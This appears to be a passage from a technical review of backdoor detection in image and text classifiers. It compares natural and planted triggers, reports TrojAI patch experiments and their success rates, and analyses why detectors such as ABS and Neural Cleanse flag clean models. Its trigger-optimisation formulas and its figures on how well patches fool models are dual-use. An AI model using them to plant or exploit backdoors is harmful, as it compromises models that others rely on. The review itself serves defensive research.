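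The second premise is the easiest to dispute, because a detector such as Neural Cleanse measures patterns and provides no direct evidence of tampering. But the owner's next step depends on whether somebody planted a backdoor. If so, the owner should stop trusting the supplier and check any other models from the same source. If ordinary training caused the weakness, accusing the supplier would be unfair, and another model trained on the same data might well have the same problem.

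The distinction also matters because natural backdoors are common. Tao and colleagues found at least one in every clean model they examined. A detector that reported all of them would report every model, clean or poisoned, so it could not help anyone find the poisoned ones.

### The argument that the alarm is useful

Tao and colleagues compare natural backdoors with software bugs. A security flaw in a program is dangerous whether a programmer put it there deliberately or made a mistake. Their argument also has three premises:

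1. The harm a trigger can do depends on how it changes the model's answers, whatever the origin of the weakness.
2. Clean models contain weaknesses that attackers can exploit as easily as planted backdoors.
3. The owner can do something about them.

If all three premises are true, an alarm about a clean model can be useful. Tao and colleagues tested the second premise on 56 models from the internet. Twenty were ImageNet classifiers from the official website of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and 20 were CIFAR-10 classifiers from two public code collections. Another 14 processed text, and two analysed computer programs. The researchers searched these clean models for the same kinds of triggers that 20 known backdoor attacks use.

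For images, they search for a trigger g that minimises

ℓ(yₜ, f(g(x))) + λ · k · [Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) / β]ᵇ

The first term comes from Neural Cleanse, and the second penalizes the amount of change, with λ and k setting its weight. Because the exponent b is greater than 1, the penalty rises steeply as the change approaches the limit β. For local changes, g uses a mask and a pattern, which may differ from image to image. To change the whole image, the program converts it into internal features, alters them, and converts the result back into an image.

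Tao and colleagues report 315 natural backdoors, counting a trigger only if it was no larger than the one in the corresponding planted attack. A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, made one ImageNet classifier assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to the target class. The planted trigger they compare it with covered 4.6% of the image.

They sort the image triggers into four types by how they measure the change. The table gives the success rate of triggers meant to work on all source classes, averaged over the 20 CIFAR-10 models.

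| Class | What the search limits | Type of trigger and average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| I | Number of changed pixels | Patch in a fixed place, 88%; patch whose place and pattern vary with the image, 84%; pattern whose shape also varies, 58%; half of another image, nearly 100% |
| II | Overall size of the pixel changes | Slight warping, 32%; faint hidden code, 96% |
| III | Largest change to any pixel | Blended-in picture, 86%; reflection, 80%; stripes, 69% |
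| IV | Change in the image's internal features | Colour filter, 68%; change of style, such as sunrise lighting, 90% |

These averages are probably higher than the rate for a typical target class, because Tao and colleagues tried five or six target classes per model and report the highest success rate. They also count images that already belong to the target class, which raises the figures further. Even so, the best fixed patch worked on more than 75% of images in each of the 20 models. Tao and colleagues conclude from the low figure for warping that natural backdoors of this kind do not occur in practice.

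Existing scanners found far fewer natural backdoors than the total of 315. Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS 53, and a newer method called DualTanh 65. These were all patches, while the 315 include every class in the table, so part of the gap comes from a broader search. The 24 from Neural Cleanse are patterns with a high success rate, regardless of their anomaly index, so 24 is not the number of clean models it would wrongly report.

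### Where natural backdoors come from

Tao and colleagues think the training data are the main cause of natural backdoors. To test this, they optimised triggers on three CIFAR-10 classifiers at once and tried them on five others with different designs. Most of the triggers worked on more than 70% of images. In the 2024 version of the paper, they also trained three classifiers, each on a random 80% of the same data, and made a patch for each. The patches were mostly blue, and each worked on the other two classifiers with success rates of 81% to 96%.

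Network design and training procedure had smaller effects. Triggers usually worked better on networks of the same family, and training with smaller batches of images lowered the triggers' success rates by around 20%.

These results are good evidence that differently designed networks trained on the same data share weaknesses. They are weaker evidence that the data caused those weaknesses, because no experiment used a different set of images for the same classes. Even two random 80% samples share about 64% of the full set. It would be more direct evidence if triggers failed on models trained with entirely different images of the same classes.

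### What the owner can do about them

Defences designed for planted backdoors did poorly against natural ones. Tao and colleagues tested STRIP on images carrying natural patch triggers that work on all classes, with STRIP set to wrongly reject 1% of ordinary images. It missed at least 20% of the triggered images for 17 of the 20 ImageNet classifiers. They argue that a natural trigger uses features the model has learned for ordinary images, so blending in another picture weakens its effect. STRIP may therefore raise fewer false alarms about adversarial patches than its underlying assumption suggests, but only because it misses more of the attacks.

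A form of retraining called model hardening worked better. During training, a program keeps generating new triggers, and the model learns to give the correct answer despite them. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, hardening against patches cut their success rate from 95% to 27%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. Triggers made from half of another image still worked every time. Hardening against changes of style reduced the success rate of patches only to 82%, so the owner would have to harden the model against each class of trigger separately.

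The third premise is therefore partly true. An owner can make natural backdoors less reliable, with some loss of accuracy, but cannot yet remove all of them.

### Are natural and planted backdoors equally dangerous?

Tao and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their claim that attackers can exploit natural and injected backdoors equally. To use a natural backdoor, an attacker needs a copy of the model or one similar enough. They also cannot choose the trigger or train the model to respond to it at different positions and angles, as an attacker who plants a backdoor can. The patches with an average success rate of 88% stayed in one place on every image, which is hard to arrange with a printed sticker. In TrojAI's experiment, patches shaped like the programme's triggers were less reliable than the planted triggers.

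*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) points out that anyone may be able to exploit a natural adversarial example, while the paper's backdoors require a secret key known only to the attacker and the attacker's associates. These backdoors also need much smaller changes to the input. For an input with d numbers, the necessary change grows roughly as dᵋ, where ε is small, compared with √d for natural adversarial examples. If d is 10,000 and ε is 0.1, the changes are about 2.5 and 100, ignoring constant factors.

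Secrecy makes such a backdoor harder for the owner to find, but it also limits how many people can use it. A natural backdoor is worse in one respect, since any competent attacker with the model can look for it. Simple planted patches fall in between, because outsiders can sometimes recover them by trigger inversion.

None of this refutes the claim that natural backdoors deserve attention, since an alarm that is wrong about tampering can still be a useful warning about a weakness. All six researchers whom Tao and colleagues list for EX-RAY's published version also worked on the 2022 study of natural backdoors, so the two positions do not come from opposing groups of researchers. A detector could serve both purposes by separately reporting how small and reliable a pattern it found and how likely it is that somebody planted it. For the second result, an alarm about a clean model must still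 count as an error, because otherwise the false-positive rate would no longer measure how often a detector wrongly reports tampering.

### Why the training data may not settle the matter

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that even someone with the training images cannot tell whether a trigger was planted without making assumptions about the data or the attack. Their work is about finding poisoned training images, but the argument also matters for detectors that examine trained models.

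In their first example, an attacker pastes hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels, which remain correct. A model trained on the altered dataset becomes more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appears in a picture of something else. In the second example, nobody changes the training data, yet adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier answer "tennis ball". That answer is not plainly wrong, since the picture does contain a tennis ball. They also cite the deer antlers that Liu and colleagues found in clean CIFAR-10 models.

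Suppose one person collects photographs of cats and happens to include many with hats, while an attacker deliberately assembles exactly the same collection. Identical training on the two collections gives identical models, so no detector that examines only the data or the model can tell which came from the attacker. Detection can still work, because most attackers will not imitate natural data so closely, but every detector relies on an assumption about how planted triggers differ from ordinary features. Neural Cleanse assumes that triggers are small, and Khaddaj and colleagues note that an attacker can get around this kind of assumption with a trigger such as a hat. The opposite failure is a false alarm, in which an ordinary feature fits the assumed description of a trigger.

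Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure strength by how much the model changes when one more training image contains the feature. Let g(k) be the model's average output, on images with the feature, when exactly k of the training images contain it. A higher output means that the model favours the assigned label more clearly. The strength is then

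s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

They estimated these values by training 100,000 small models on random parts of CIFAR-10 for each of eight poisoning set-ups. They then removed the most suspicious images, usually 10% of the dataset, and trained a new model on the rest. In one set-up, accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 20% to 85%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by between 1.6 and 3.3 percentage points across the eight set-ups.

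The method does not determine whether anyone tampered with the data. A clean dataset also has a strongest feature, and a rule that always removes the top 10% would remove images from it too. Khaddaj and colleagues might not consider this a flaw. They argue that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would also make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to prefer removing the planted one. Tao and colleagues hold a similar view.

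Their justification also assumes that the trigger works badly before poisoning starts. They say that if it already worked well, the model would count as compromised. An attacker who strengthens a natural weakness does not fully fit this assumption, because each poisoned image may add less to a trigger that already works.

### A measure of natural vulnerability

Reese and colleagues took another approach, which measures natural vulnerability without searching for a trigger. They look at how a model's error rate depends on a side attribute of the image, such as cloud cover or the time of day, while the true class stays the same. Let M be 1 if the model makes a mistake and 0 if it does not, let Y be the true class, and let Z be the attribute. The effect of changing the attribute from z′ to z for images of class y is

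E[M | do(Z = z), Y = y] − E[M | do(Z = z′), Y = y]

E is the average, and do(Z = z) means setting the attribute to z. This differs from selecting images that already have that value, because those images may also differ in other ways. Reese and colleagues assume that the attributes are independent of the class and of each other, so they can use the observed error rates instead.

To allow for small samples, they turn the difference into a z-score, the standard test for comparing two proportions:

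S = (p − p′) / √[p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n + 1/n′)]

Here p is the error rate among the n images with value z, p′ is the error rate among the n′ images with value z′, and p̄ is the error rate for both groups together. They use the score only if each group contains at least five mistakes and five correct answers. A model's overall score is the highest across all classes and changes of attribute.

A high S can come from a large difference in error rates or from a large number of images. For example, if the model gets 50% of 1,000 images wrong in one group and 40% of 1,000 in the other, S is about 4.5. With the same error rates and 10,000 images in each group, S is about 14.2. S measures how certain the difference is, but not how useful it would be to an attacker.

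Reese and colleagues tested the measure on a classifier trained on more than a million satellite images to recognise about 60 kinds of place. Its accuracy was 67%. For military facilities, they compared a band of map zones, roughly between 30 and 60 degrees east, with the rest of the world and got a score of −15.5. The negative score means the model made fewer mistakes inside the band. They had tried many bands and kept the one with the most extreme score, which exaggerates the result, but a difference this large would still be very unlikely to occur by chance.

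It is harder to say that location itself caused the difference. Bases in one region may look different from those elsewhere, or the photographs may have been clearer, and the assumption of independence excludes these explanations without testing them. Location is also a poor trigger because an attacker cannot change where a base is. The measure also counts any mistake, whereas backdoor detectors look for triggers that push images into one particular class.

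Reese and colleagues suggest computing the overall score for many clean models and checking whether detectors wrongly report the high-scoring ones more often. To get a wide range of scores, they would train some models on data with exaggerated associations, such as that between playing fields and schoolyards. They left this comparison for future work, so it remains unknown whether the score predicts false alarms.

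## Whether clean classifiers contain patches that act like triggers

Reese and colleagues tested whether clean models have trigger-like patches by attacking many clean models from Round 11 of TrojAI, the image-classification round of September 2022, and recording how often the patches worked. They attacked poisoned models in the same way for comparison. Large patches worked very well on clean models. Patches about as large as TrojAI's own triggers were less reliable than those triggers, and they concluded that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to have distorted the programme's results.

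They also wanted to learn whether the clean models with the strongest patches are the ones that detectors wrongly flag as backdoored. They do not present that comparison, so the experiment is good evidence about patches but much weaker evidence about false alarms.

### The models

According to NIST's online dataset description, *image-classification-sep2022*, each model in the round classifies pictures of invented traffic signs on photographs of roads. The largest models have about 130 classes. Some models are convolutional networks (ResNet-50 or MobileNetV2, both common designs), and the rest are vision transformers, a newer type that divides the image into small squares and relates them to one another. Reese and colleagues attacked the test set's 108 clean and 108 poisoned models.

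A poisoned model has one, two or four triggers. Some are polygons on the sign, and others are "Instagram" filters that change the colours of the image. A trigger may also work only under certain conditions, such as when a polygon is on a certain part of the sign or is the right colour.

These models are probably harder to fool with a patch than ordinary classifiers. The evaluators used adversarial training at varying strengths, which involves altering images to fool the model and training it to classify them correctly. According to NIST, some of the clean models' training images also contained triggers but kept their correct labels, which trained the models to ignore polygons on signs. Reese and colleagues explain that the evaluators wanted robust models to widen the difference between adversarial examples and backdoors. However, adversarial training mainly protects against slight changes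 spread over the whole image, while a patch changes a few pixels completely.

### Why the patches had to resemble TrojAI's triggers

An attacker could not use every patch that works on a computer. A program can paste a patch across the edge of a building and the sky behind it, but a real sticker has to lie on a surface. Reese and colleagues saw no good way to judge automatically how plausible each patch was, so they studied only patches that closely resembled the programme's polygon triggers.

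They focused on polygons because the evaluators had planted them and the competing teams had tuned their detectors to look for them. The polygons are also part of what separates the poisoned models from the clean ones. If a clean model had a polygon patch that worked as well as a trigger, a detector could find it and report a backdoor, which TrojAI would count as an error. Instagram triggers mattered less because the teams could usually detect them by other means and used trigger inversion mainly for polygons.

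### Making the image pipeline differentiable

To optimise a patch, the attacker needs to know how a small change to each of its pixels would affect the classifier's output. Gradient descent calculates this by working backwards from the output through every step that produced it. Each step must therefore be differentiable, which roughly means that a tiny change in its input causes a proportionally tiny change in its output.

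The evaluators' image-generation program did not meet this condition. It made a poisoned image by placing a sign at random on part of a street scene, adding the polygon, and then applying effects such as rain and fog. It chose the polygon's position by rejection sampling, drawing random positions until one was suitable. The decision to accept or reject a position has no gradient that gradient descent could use, and the code for rain and fog was not differentiable either.

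Pasting the patch onto the finished picture would have avoided both problems, but the patch would then have covered the rain and fog, whereas a real trigger lies underneath them. Reese and colleagues instead adapted the pipeline, though they do not describe the replacement steps. The new version takes a picture without weather effects, adds the patch, and produces an image essentially identical to those the model was trained on. In the notation used earlier, the classifier receives

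x′ = T((1 − m) * x + m * p)

where T stands for the weather and other effects added at the end. Gradient descent can then change the patch p while the classifier's weights stay fixed.

### Six kinds of patch

Reese and colleagues optimised each patch to make the model misclassify the images and give the same wrong answer every time. They picked the source class at random for each attack. They do not mention choosing a target class, and they later checked which class each patch led to, so the target probably resulted from the optimisation.

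The experiments used three sizes of patch in each of two places, the top right corner of the background and the sign itself. All images were 256 by 256 pixels. Each model was attacked five times with each combination of size and place, from different random starting points, for a total of 30 attacks per model and 6,480 overall.

| Place | Size | ASR of the optimised patches |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 48 pixels | Consistently high, with little difference between attacks on the same model |
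| Background | 32 pixels | Slightly lower, with more variation between models |
| Background | 16 pixels | Median usually below 20%, but high for some attacks on certain models |
| Sign | 50–75% of the sign | Similar to the largest background patch, but more variable |
| Sign | 35–50% of the sign | Lower and more variable, with a tail of very successful attacks on poisoned models only |
| Sign | 5–15% of the sign | Better on average than the smallest background patch, with a similar tail for poisoned models only |

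The last row matters most because its patches match the polygon triggers in size and position. The large patches on signs are a poor test for natural backdoors, because a person may not recognise a sign either when a patch hides up to three quarters of it.

Reese and colleagues suggest that the largest background patch succeeds because the classifier treats it as the main sign in the picture. Brown and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their toaster sticker.

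They also suggest that small patches do better on the sign than in the background because of their location. Size could be another reason. If the 16-pixel patch is a square, it covers 256 pixels, or about 0.4% of the image. A patch covering 5–15% of a 100-by-100-pixel sign would have 500 to 1,500 pixels, about two to six times as many.

For each model, Reese and colleagues recorded the median and maximum ASR of the five attacks. The maximum is more relevant to false alarms because a detector usually flags a model based on the most suspicious pattern it finds. An attacker would also use the most effective patch available.

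Success rates for clean and poisoned models had similar distributions, with slightly lower averages for the poisoned ones. The main difference was in the tail (the last two rows of the table), where a few patches on signs worked extremely well on poisoned models and no patches of the same size did as well on clean ones.

### Patches that recovered a planted trigger

To examine the tail for the smallest sign patches, Reese and colleagues took poisoned models with an attack success rate above 80% and compared the patches with the planted triggers, both in appearance and in the class they led to. Of the patches whose source class had a planted trigger, 73% led to the same class as that trigger. Of the patches whose source class had no planted trigger, 18% still led to the target class of some trigger in the model.

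The 73% is far too high to be a coincidence, because in a model with 50 classes, a patch that led to a random wrong class would match a particular trigger's target about 2% of the time. Most of the matching patches also looked like the original triggers, although the optimisation had no information about those triggers. So in most of these cases, the search for an adversarial patch had found the backdoor.

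The 18% is harder to interpret because the rate expected by chance depends on the number of classes. If a model has four triggers that all have different targets, chance alone would produce a match about 8% of the time with 50 classes, but 29% of the time with 15. If the figure is above chance, some models may respond weakly to a trigger even on signs outside its source class, despite training meant to prevent this.

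In one case, a patch on the sign had the same effect as an Instagram trigger, even though the original trigger was in the background. A recovered pattern can therefore reveal a backdoor without looking like the planted trigger.

Choosing source classes at random helps explain why these recoveries form only a small tail. If a model has 100 classes and one trigger that works on a single source class, five randomly chosen source classes will include the right one only about 5% of the time. With four triggers for four different source classes, the chance of including at least one of those classes is still below 20%.

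Reese and colleagues then removed every patch that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, regardless of how well the patch worked. For all six kinds of patch, those that remained had similar success rates on clean and poisoned models. Planting a backdoor apparently does not make a model more vulnerable to unrelated patches. A detector that searches a poisoned model but misses the trigger would therefore find much the same patterns as in a clean model.

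### Black, noisy and unfamiliar patches

A patch might change the model's answer simply by covering part of the image or by adding something unusual to it. To test this, Reese and colleagues repeated the attacks with three patches they had not optimised: a black patch, a patch of random noise, and a picture of a traffic sign that was not one of the model's classes.

The black and noise patches had no effect in the background at any size. Reese and colleagues think the classifier treats them as part of the scenery. The unfamiliar sign sometimes worked, but much less well than an optimised patch. Adding a second sign to the picture therefore does not fully explain why the optimised background patches worked.

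The black, noise and unfamiliar-sign patches all worked better on the sign itself than in the background, and the black patch worked best there. At the smallest size, the noise and unfamiliar-sign patches almost always had an attack success rate (ASR) below 10%, while the black patch reached higher rates in some attacks. Optimised patches did better than all three in every comparison. Covering part of the sign therefore explains some of the errors, but a patch needs the right content to act like a trigger.

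A sign from one of the model's classes would have been a useful further control, similar to the photograph of a toaster that Brown and colleagues used, because an unfamiliar sign cannot be evidence for any of those classes. Without this control, one cannot tell how much better the large background patches are at producing a class prediction than an ordinary picture of that class.

### An apparent misprint in the 80% limit

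Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities exist but are weaker than planted triggers, which the evaluators had designed to work almost every time. As evidence, they write that no small patch on a sign "having the same source or target label as an intentional trigger" had an attack success rate above 80%.

This cannot be what they meant. They report earlier that patches typically had a very high ASR when they had the same source and target classes as a planted trigger, and those patches account for much of the tail. The conclusion is also mainly about clean models, which have no planted triggers, so the sentence as printed does not apply to them. The word "not" seems to be missing before "having". With that correction, the sentence means that no small sign patch unrelated to a planted trigger exceeded 80%. The limit has this meaning below.

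Even after the correction, the numbers are hard to reconcile if the 18% describes only patches with an ASR above 80%. The other 82% of patches in that group would then all exceed the limit while sharing neither a source nor a target class with a planted trigger. The numbers are consistent if Reese and colleagues first selected *models* with an ASR above 80% and then counted all the small sign patches made for those models, including weak ones. Their wording allows this reading but does not confirm it.

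### Whether the patches caused false alarms

Reese and colleagues describe planted triggers as "effectively a different class of attack" from natural vulnerabilities. They therefore consider TrojAI's division into clean and poisoned models sound, and see no sign that natural vulnerabilities interfered with its measures of detector performance. But they accept that natural patches can divert a search for planted triggers, and that some have worryingly high success rates.

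The results support the claim that small natural patches are weaker than planted triggers in these models. The claim about detector performance needs more evidence. The objections below are this report's own analysis of the experiment.

Reese and colleagues report how success rates were distributed across groups of models, but do not compare the strength of each clean model's patches with that model's detector scores. Suppose ten of the 108 clean models had patches that worked on 75% of images, and a detector wrongly flagged exactly those ten as backdoored. Patches could then explain all of its false alarms, even though every patch was below the 80% limit.

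Another result from TrojAI gives some indirect support to their conclusion. Reese and colleagues took the best detector from each team and found only one clean model, out of 108, that at least half of these detectors misjudged. If natural patches had misled most detectors about the same models, the number should have been higher. But one model is far too few to measure a correlation, and the count excludes errors shared by fewer than half of the teams. With six teams, for example, every detector could wrongly report a third of the clean models without adding to the count, as long as no more than two detectors were wrong about the same model.

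Some of the detectors did not search for patches. Reese and colleagues list an AUC of 0.99 in this round for a detector that examines only a model's weights, and 0.86 for one based on trigger inversion. The weight-based detector does not look for patches, so an adversarial patch cannot mislead it in the same way. The small number of shared errors may therefore be weak evidence about trigger inversion, the method that patches are most likely to confuse.

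### Comparing a patch with a reconstructed trigger

Separating clean models from poisoned ones may be harder than the gap between an 80% limit and a trigger that works almost every time suggests. A detector does not have the planted trigger, so it has to compare patterns it found itself, and its reconstruction of a trigger may work less well than the original.

Reese and colleagues describe this problem in their account of ODSCAN, a trigger-inversion detector for object-detection models. Natural adversarial patches can have an attack success rate (ASR) above 50% in these models. A backdoored model may respond only to a very specific trigger, and ODSCAN often recovers a version of it with an ASR of just 50–70%. An ASR in this range is not enough to tell whether a pattern came from a backdoor, so ODSCAN also uses the model's confidence in individual detections.

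The problem may have been smaller in Round 11, where patches that reproduced a trigger's change of class typically had a very high ASR. However, the evaluators produced those patches knowing the polygons' size and position. A detector that had to infer both might recover weaker versions.

### How much of each model the search covered

Choosing a source class at random is reasonable for estimating how well a typical patch works, but less suitable for finding the strongest patch in a model, which is what a detector searches for. A model with 100 classes has 9,900 ordered pairs of source and target classes, and the five attacks with small sign patches covered at most five of the 100 source classes.

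On the corrected reading, none of the 540 such attacks on the 108 clean models had an ASR above 80%. At the 95% confidence level, the share of source classes with a patch above 80% could be as high as about 0.55%. If such classes were spread evenly, a model with 100 classes would have a 43% chance of containing at least one. This calculation treats the attacks as independent and assumes that the optimisation finds a strong patch whenever one exists. Five attacks per model therefore cannot rule out that many clean models have a strong patch for at least one source class.

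Real detectors could not search everything either, because NIST allowed them 15 minutes per model, or less than a tenth of a second per pair of classes in a 100-class model. For Neural Cleanse, which does not search pair by pair, the experiment may even overstate the risk, because a pattern that works on all source classes is harder to find in a clean model than a patch that works on just one. The limited search matters most for detectors that examine many pairs of classes.

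NIST also gave detectors only 20 clean example images with each model, while the evaluators had the pipeline that generated the images. With so few examples, a search is more likely to produce a pattern that works only on the images used to find it, a problem Liu and colleagues warned about.

A more direct test would search every source class of each clean model for its strongest patch, run several trigger-inversion detectors on the same models, and check whether the detectors' scores rise with patch strength. Scores would be more useful than yes-or-no verdicts because so few clean models were widely misjudged. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2022) lists the test models as available, so other researchers could run this test.

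### Whether the limit applies to other classifiers

The 80% limit does not hold for all clean classifiers. Tao and colleagues found a small patch for one clean ImageNet model that had a success rate of about 94%. Part of the difference may be that they reported the best of several target classes. They also tested normally trained models from public collections, while TrojAI's evaluators trained theirs to resist attacks and ignore stray polygons. That training may have helped keep small patches below 80% in Round 11, and classifiers that people download may not have the same protection.

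## Why some clean models are reported and others are not

Only one clean model in Round 11 misled at least half of the teams' detectors, so that round reveals little about why false alarms occur. Round 2, from August 2020, is more informative. Its public part contained 552 clean and 552 poisoned image classifiers, which used 22 network designs and had 5 to 25 classes each. According to *EX-RAY*, most teams could not get an AUC above 0.80 in this round, and their detectors raised many false alarms. The paper closely examines the clean models reported by ABS, the detector that starts from suspicious neurons.

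### Classes that differ only in a small symbol

Each class in Round 2 is an invented traffic sign, usually a coloured shape with a symbol in the middle. In clean model #123, two of the signs are blue octagons that differ only in their small symbols. ABS searched for a pattern that makes the model classify images of one octagon as the other, and found a small patch resembling the second octagon's symbol. Both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported the model as backdoored.

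The classifier works as it should in this case. If two signs differ only in their symbol, an accurate classifier must change its output when the symbol changes, so a pattern about as large as the symbol is enough to change the output. Planted triggers can be just as small. The trigger in poisoned model #7 from the same round was a purple polygon much smaller than the sign, so a detector that uses only size cannot tell the two cases apart.

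Model #123 may not have a natural backdoor as Tao and colleagues define it. They require that a person would still put the altered image in its original class. If the patch covers the old symbol and shows the new one, a person might well read the sign as the second octagon too.

The same thing happens with photographs. *EX-RAY* gives the size of the smallest pattern found for each of the 90 ordered pairs of classes in two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one clean and one poisoned. In the clean classifier, the median size is 60, but the pattern that turns cats into dogs has a size of only 24. In the poisoned classifier, the pattern for the planted backdoor, from automobiles to airplanes, has a size of 21. A size limit would have to fall between 21 and 24 to separate these two models, and nobody could choose such a limit in advance. A pattern of size 21 also turns ships into airplanes in the poisoned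 classifier, although the attacker did not target ships. One possible explanation is that ships and airplanes look alike to the model, since the same change takes a pattern of only 29 in the clean classifier. Another is that the trigger had some effect on other classes.

Ordinary classification errors can add to the problem. Reese and colleagues write that the false positives that TrojAI teams had to filter out were often just misclassification errors. Suppose a classifier already assigns a share e of the source class to the target class, and a pattern moves a share s of the remaining images there. The measured success rate is then

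e + (1 − e) · s

If the detector requires 80% and e is 2%, the pattern has to move about 80% of the remaining images. If e is 30%, it has to move only 71% of them. The evaluators tried to limit this effect by training accurate models, but it still caused problems throughout the programme. Such a false alarm provides little information about adversarial patches, and the owner can find the weakness by counting the model's mistakes on ordinary images.

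### How large a pattern the search may use

ABS needs an upper limit on the size of the patterns it considers. The polygon triggers in the public part of Round 2 ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels, roughly the area of a 9-by-9 square to that of a 57-by-57 square, so a low limit misses the larger triggers. When the researchers raised the limit from 400 to 3,200 pixels, false alarms increased substantially. At 3,200 pixels, ABS reported over 400 of the 552 clean models.

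Let s be the size of the smallest pattern that works on a given model, and B the limit. A perfect search reports the model whenever

s ≤ B

Raising the limit B can add reports but not remove them, because every pattern allowed under the old limit is still allowed. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models with s ≤ B, and the detection rate is the share of poisoned models with s ≤ B. These relationships hold only approximately for ABS, because a real search sometimes misses the smallest pattern.

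At a limit of 900 pixels, ABS reported 254 of the 276 models with polygon triggers, but also 218 (39.5%) of the clean models. Raising the limit to 3,200 pixels could therefore find at most 22 more backdoors, and it added more than 180 false alarms. The tradeoff is worse if backdoors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 models were poisoned, ABS would find about 9 of them at the lower limit and raise about 390 false alarms. The higher limit would find at most one more and increase the false alarms to over 700.

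Keeping the limit low is also unsafe, because an attacker can choose a larger trigger. Some attacks, such as the composite attack mentioned earlier, use triggers as large as ordinary objects. In a reflection attack, the trigger looks like another picture reflected in a window. A hidden-trigger attack never shows the trigger in the training images and needs a larger trigger to work well. *EX-RAY* tested ABS on all three attacks with larger limits.

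| Attack and dataset | Limit in pixels | Backdoored models reported | Clean models reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, CIFAR-10 | 600 | 5 of 5 | 20 of 20 |
| Reflection, CIFAR-10 | 256 | 5 of 5 | 17 of 20 |
| Hidden trigger, ImageNet | 4,000 | 6 of 6 | 16 of 17 |

ABS found every backdoor, but it also reported nearly every clean model as backdoored. A CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels, so a 600-pixel pattern can replace more than half of it. Almost any classifier will change its prediction when that much of the image is replaced.

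### How many clean images the detector has

In Round 3, ABS reported 208 of 504 clean models (41%) in a search for polygon triggers with a limit of 1,600 pixels. For Round 4, the evaluators cut the number of clean example images from 10–20 to 2–5, and ABS reported 355 of 504 clean models (70%) with a limit of 1,200 pixels. The lower limit should have reduced the false alarms, so something else must have increased them.

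*EX-RAY* attributes the increase to having fewer images, because a search can easily find a pattern that works on every image when there are only a few. If a pattern has an independent 50% chance of working on each image, the chance that it works on all of them is 12.5% for 3 images but about 0.003% for 15. A search also tries many patterns and keeps the best, which makes accidental successes more common. This explanation is plausible, but the evaluators also changed other things in Round 4, and no experiment varied only the number of images.

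### Clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged

To find clean models that were difficult for detectors in general, not just for ABS, Reese and colleagues took the best submission from each team in Rounds 1 to 12. They called a clean model a natural vulnerability candidate if at least half of these submissions gave it a score on the wrong side of 0.5.

| Round | Task | Clean test models | Candidates | Share |
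|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image classification | 50 | 7 | 14% |
| 2 | Image classification | 72 | 2 | 3% |
| 3 | Image classification | 144 | 11 | 8% |
| 4 | Image classification | 144 | 6 | 4% |
| 5 | Text | 252 | 36 | 14% |
| 6 | Text | 240 | 16 | 7% |
| 7 | Text | 192 | 8 | 4% |
| 8 | Text | 180 | 7 | 4% |
| 9 | Text | 216 | 22 | 10% |
| 10 | Object detection in images | 72 | 8 | 11% |
| 11 | Image classification | 108 | 1 | 1% |
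| 12 | PDF malware detection | 60 | 2 | 3% |

Only 27 of the 126 candidates are image classifiers and 89 are text models, so most of this evidence comes from models that an image patch can't be applied to.

Reese and colleagues then looked for training settings that the candidates had in common. They left out Rounds 2, 11 and 12, which had too few candidates, so the only image classifiers in the comparison were the 24 from Rounds 1, 3 and 4. They tested each setting separately, in four steps:

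1. List the setting's values for the candidates in a round, such as the number of classes in each model.
2. Draw 10,000 random groups of models, each as large as the group of candidates.
3. Measure how far the candidates' values are from those of each random group, and take the average distance.
4. Compute the same average for each random group against the others, and compare.

A setting counts as significant if the candidates' average distance is larger than that of 95% of the random groups. For numerical settings, the distance between two groups is

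D = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

where F(x) and G(x) are the shares of the two groups with values up to x. If one of six candidates has a value up to 10, compared with four of the six models in a random group, D is at least 0.5. For settings such as the network design, the researchers used the largest difference in the share of any one category. The test requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which is useful because the settings are of many different kinds.

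In Round 4, the only significant setting was the strength of adversarial training, ε, which is the largest change the training procedure could make to an image. The six candidates most often had the largest ε available. However, many other clean models also had a large ε, and most teams judged them correctly.

This is weak evidence by itself. If 20 unrelated settings had no effect, the chance that at least one would pass a 95% threshold is about 64%, and here one setting passed based on six models. Round 5 provides some support, because its candidates also tended to have had stronger adversarial training, but those were text models.

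The training data also had an effect in Round 5. The models classified the sentiment of texts, and the evaluators had trained each on one of 11 datasets. Half of the 36 candidates had been trained on the same dataset, a collection of Amazon reviews of groceries and gourmet food. Reese and colleagues found a similar concentration in Rounds 6 and 9, which also used text. They suggest that either the data gave the models real weaknesses or the dataset was so different from the others that the detectors did not generalise to it. In the second case, a false alarm would result from the detector's training, and the clean model need not be easier to attack.

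The candidates' final losses were also often unusual, sometimes higher and sometimes lower than those of other clean models. None of the patterns appeared in every round. Reese and colleagues conclude that certain settings raise the chance of a false alarm but do not guarantee one, and they did not establish a cause. They also did not check whether the candidates had any natural vulnerability, although the name suggests one.

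### Does adversarial training help or hurt?

The Round 4 finding seems to conflict with what *EX-RAY* reports about Round 3. According to that paper, IARPA introduced adversarial training in Round 3 to move the classes further apart and suppress natural triggers. With the same size limit, ABS had a lower false-positive rate in Round 3 than in Round 2, as one would expect if the training had worked.

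Both findings could be correct. *EX-RAY* compares two rounds using one detector, while Reese and colleagues compare models within a single round using several detectors. A possible but untested explanation is that adversarial training weakens small patches on average but still makes the most strongly trained models look unusual to a detector tuned on other models.

Reese and colleagues also found a possible link between adversarial training and detector scores among the poisoned models of Rounds 4 and 6. In Round 4, models with the middle of three levels of training iterations seemed slightly easier to detect than those with the lowest or highest. This rise and fall is hard to explain, and because the models were poisoned, it concerns missed backdoors rather than false alarms.

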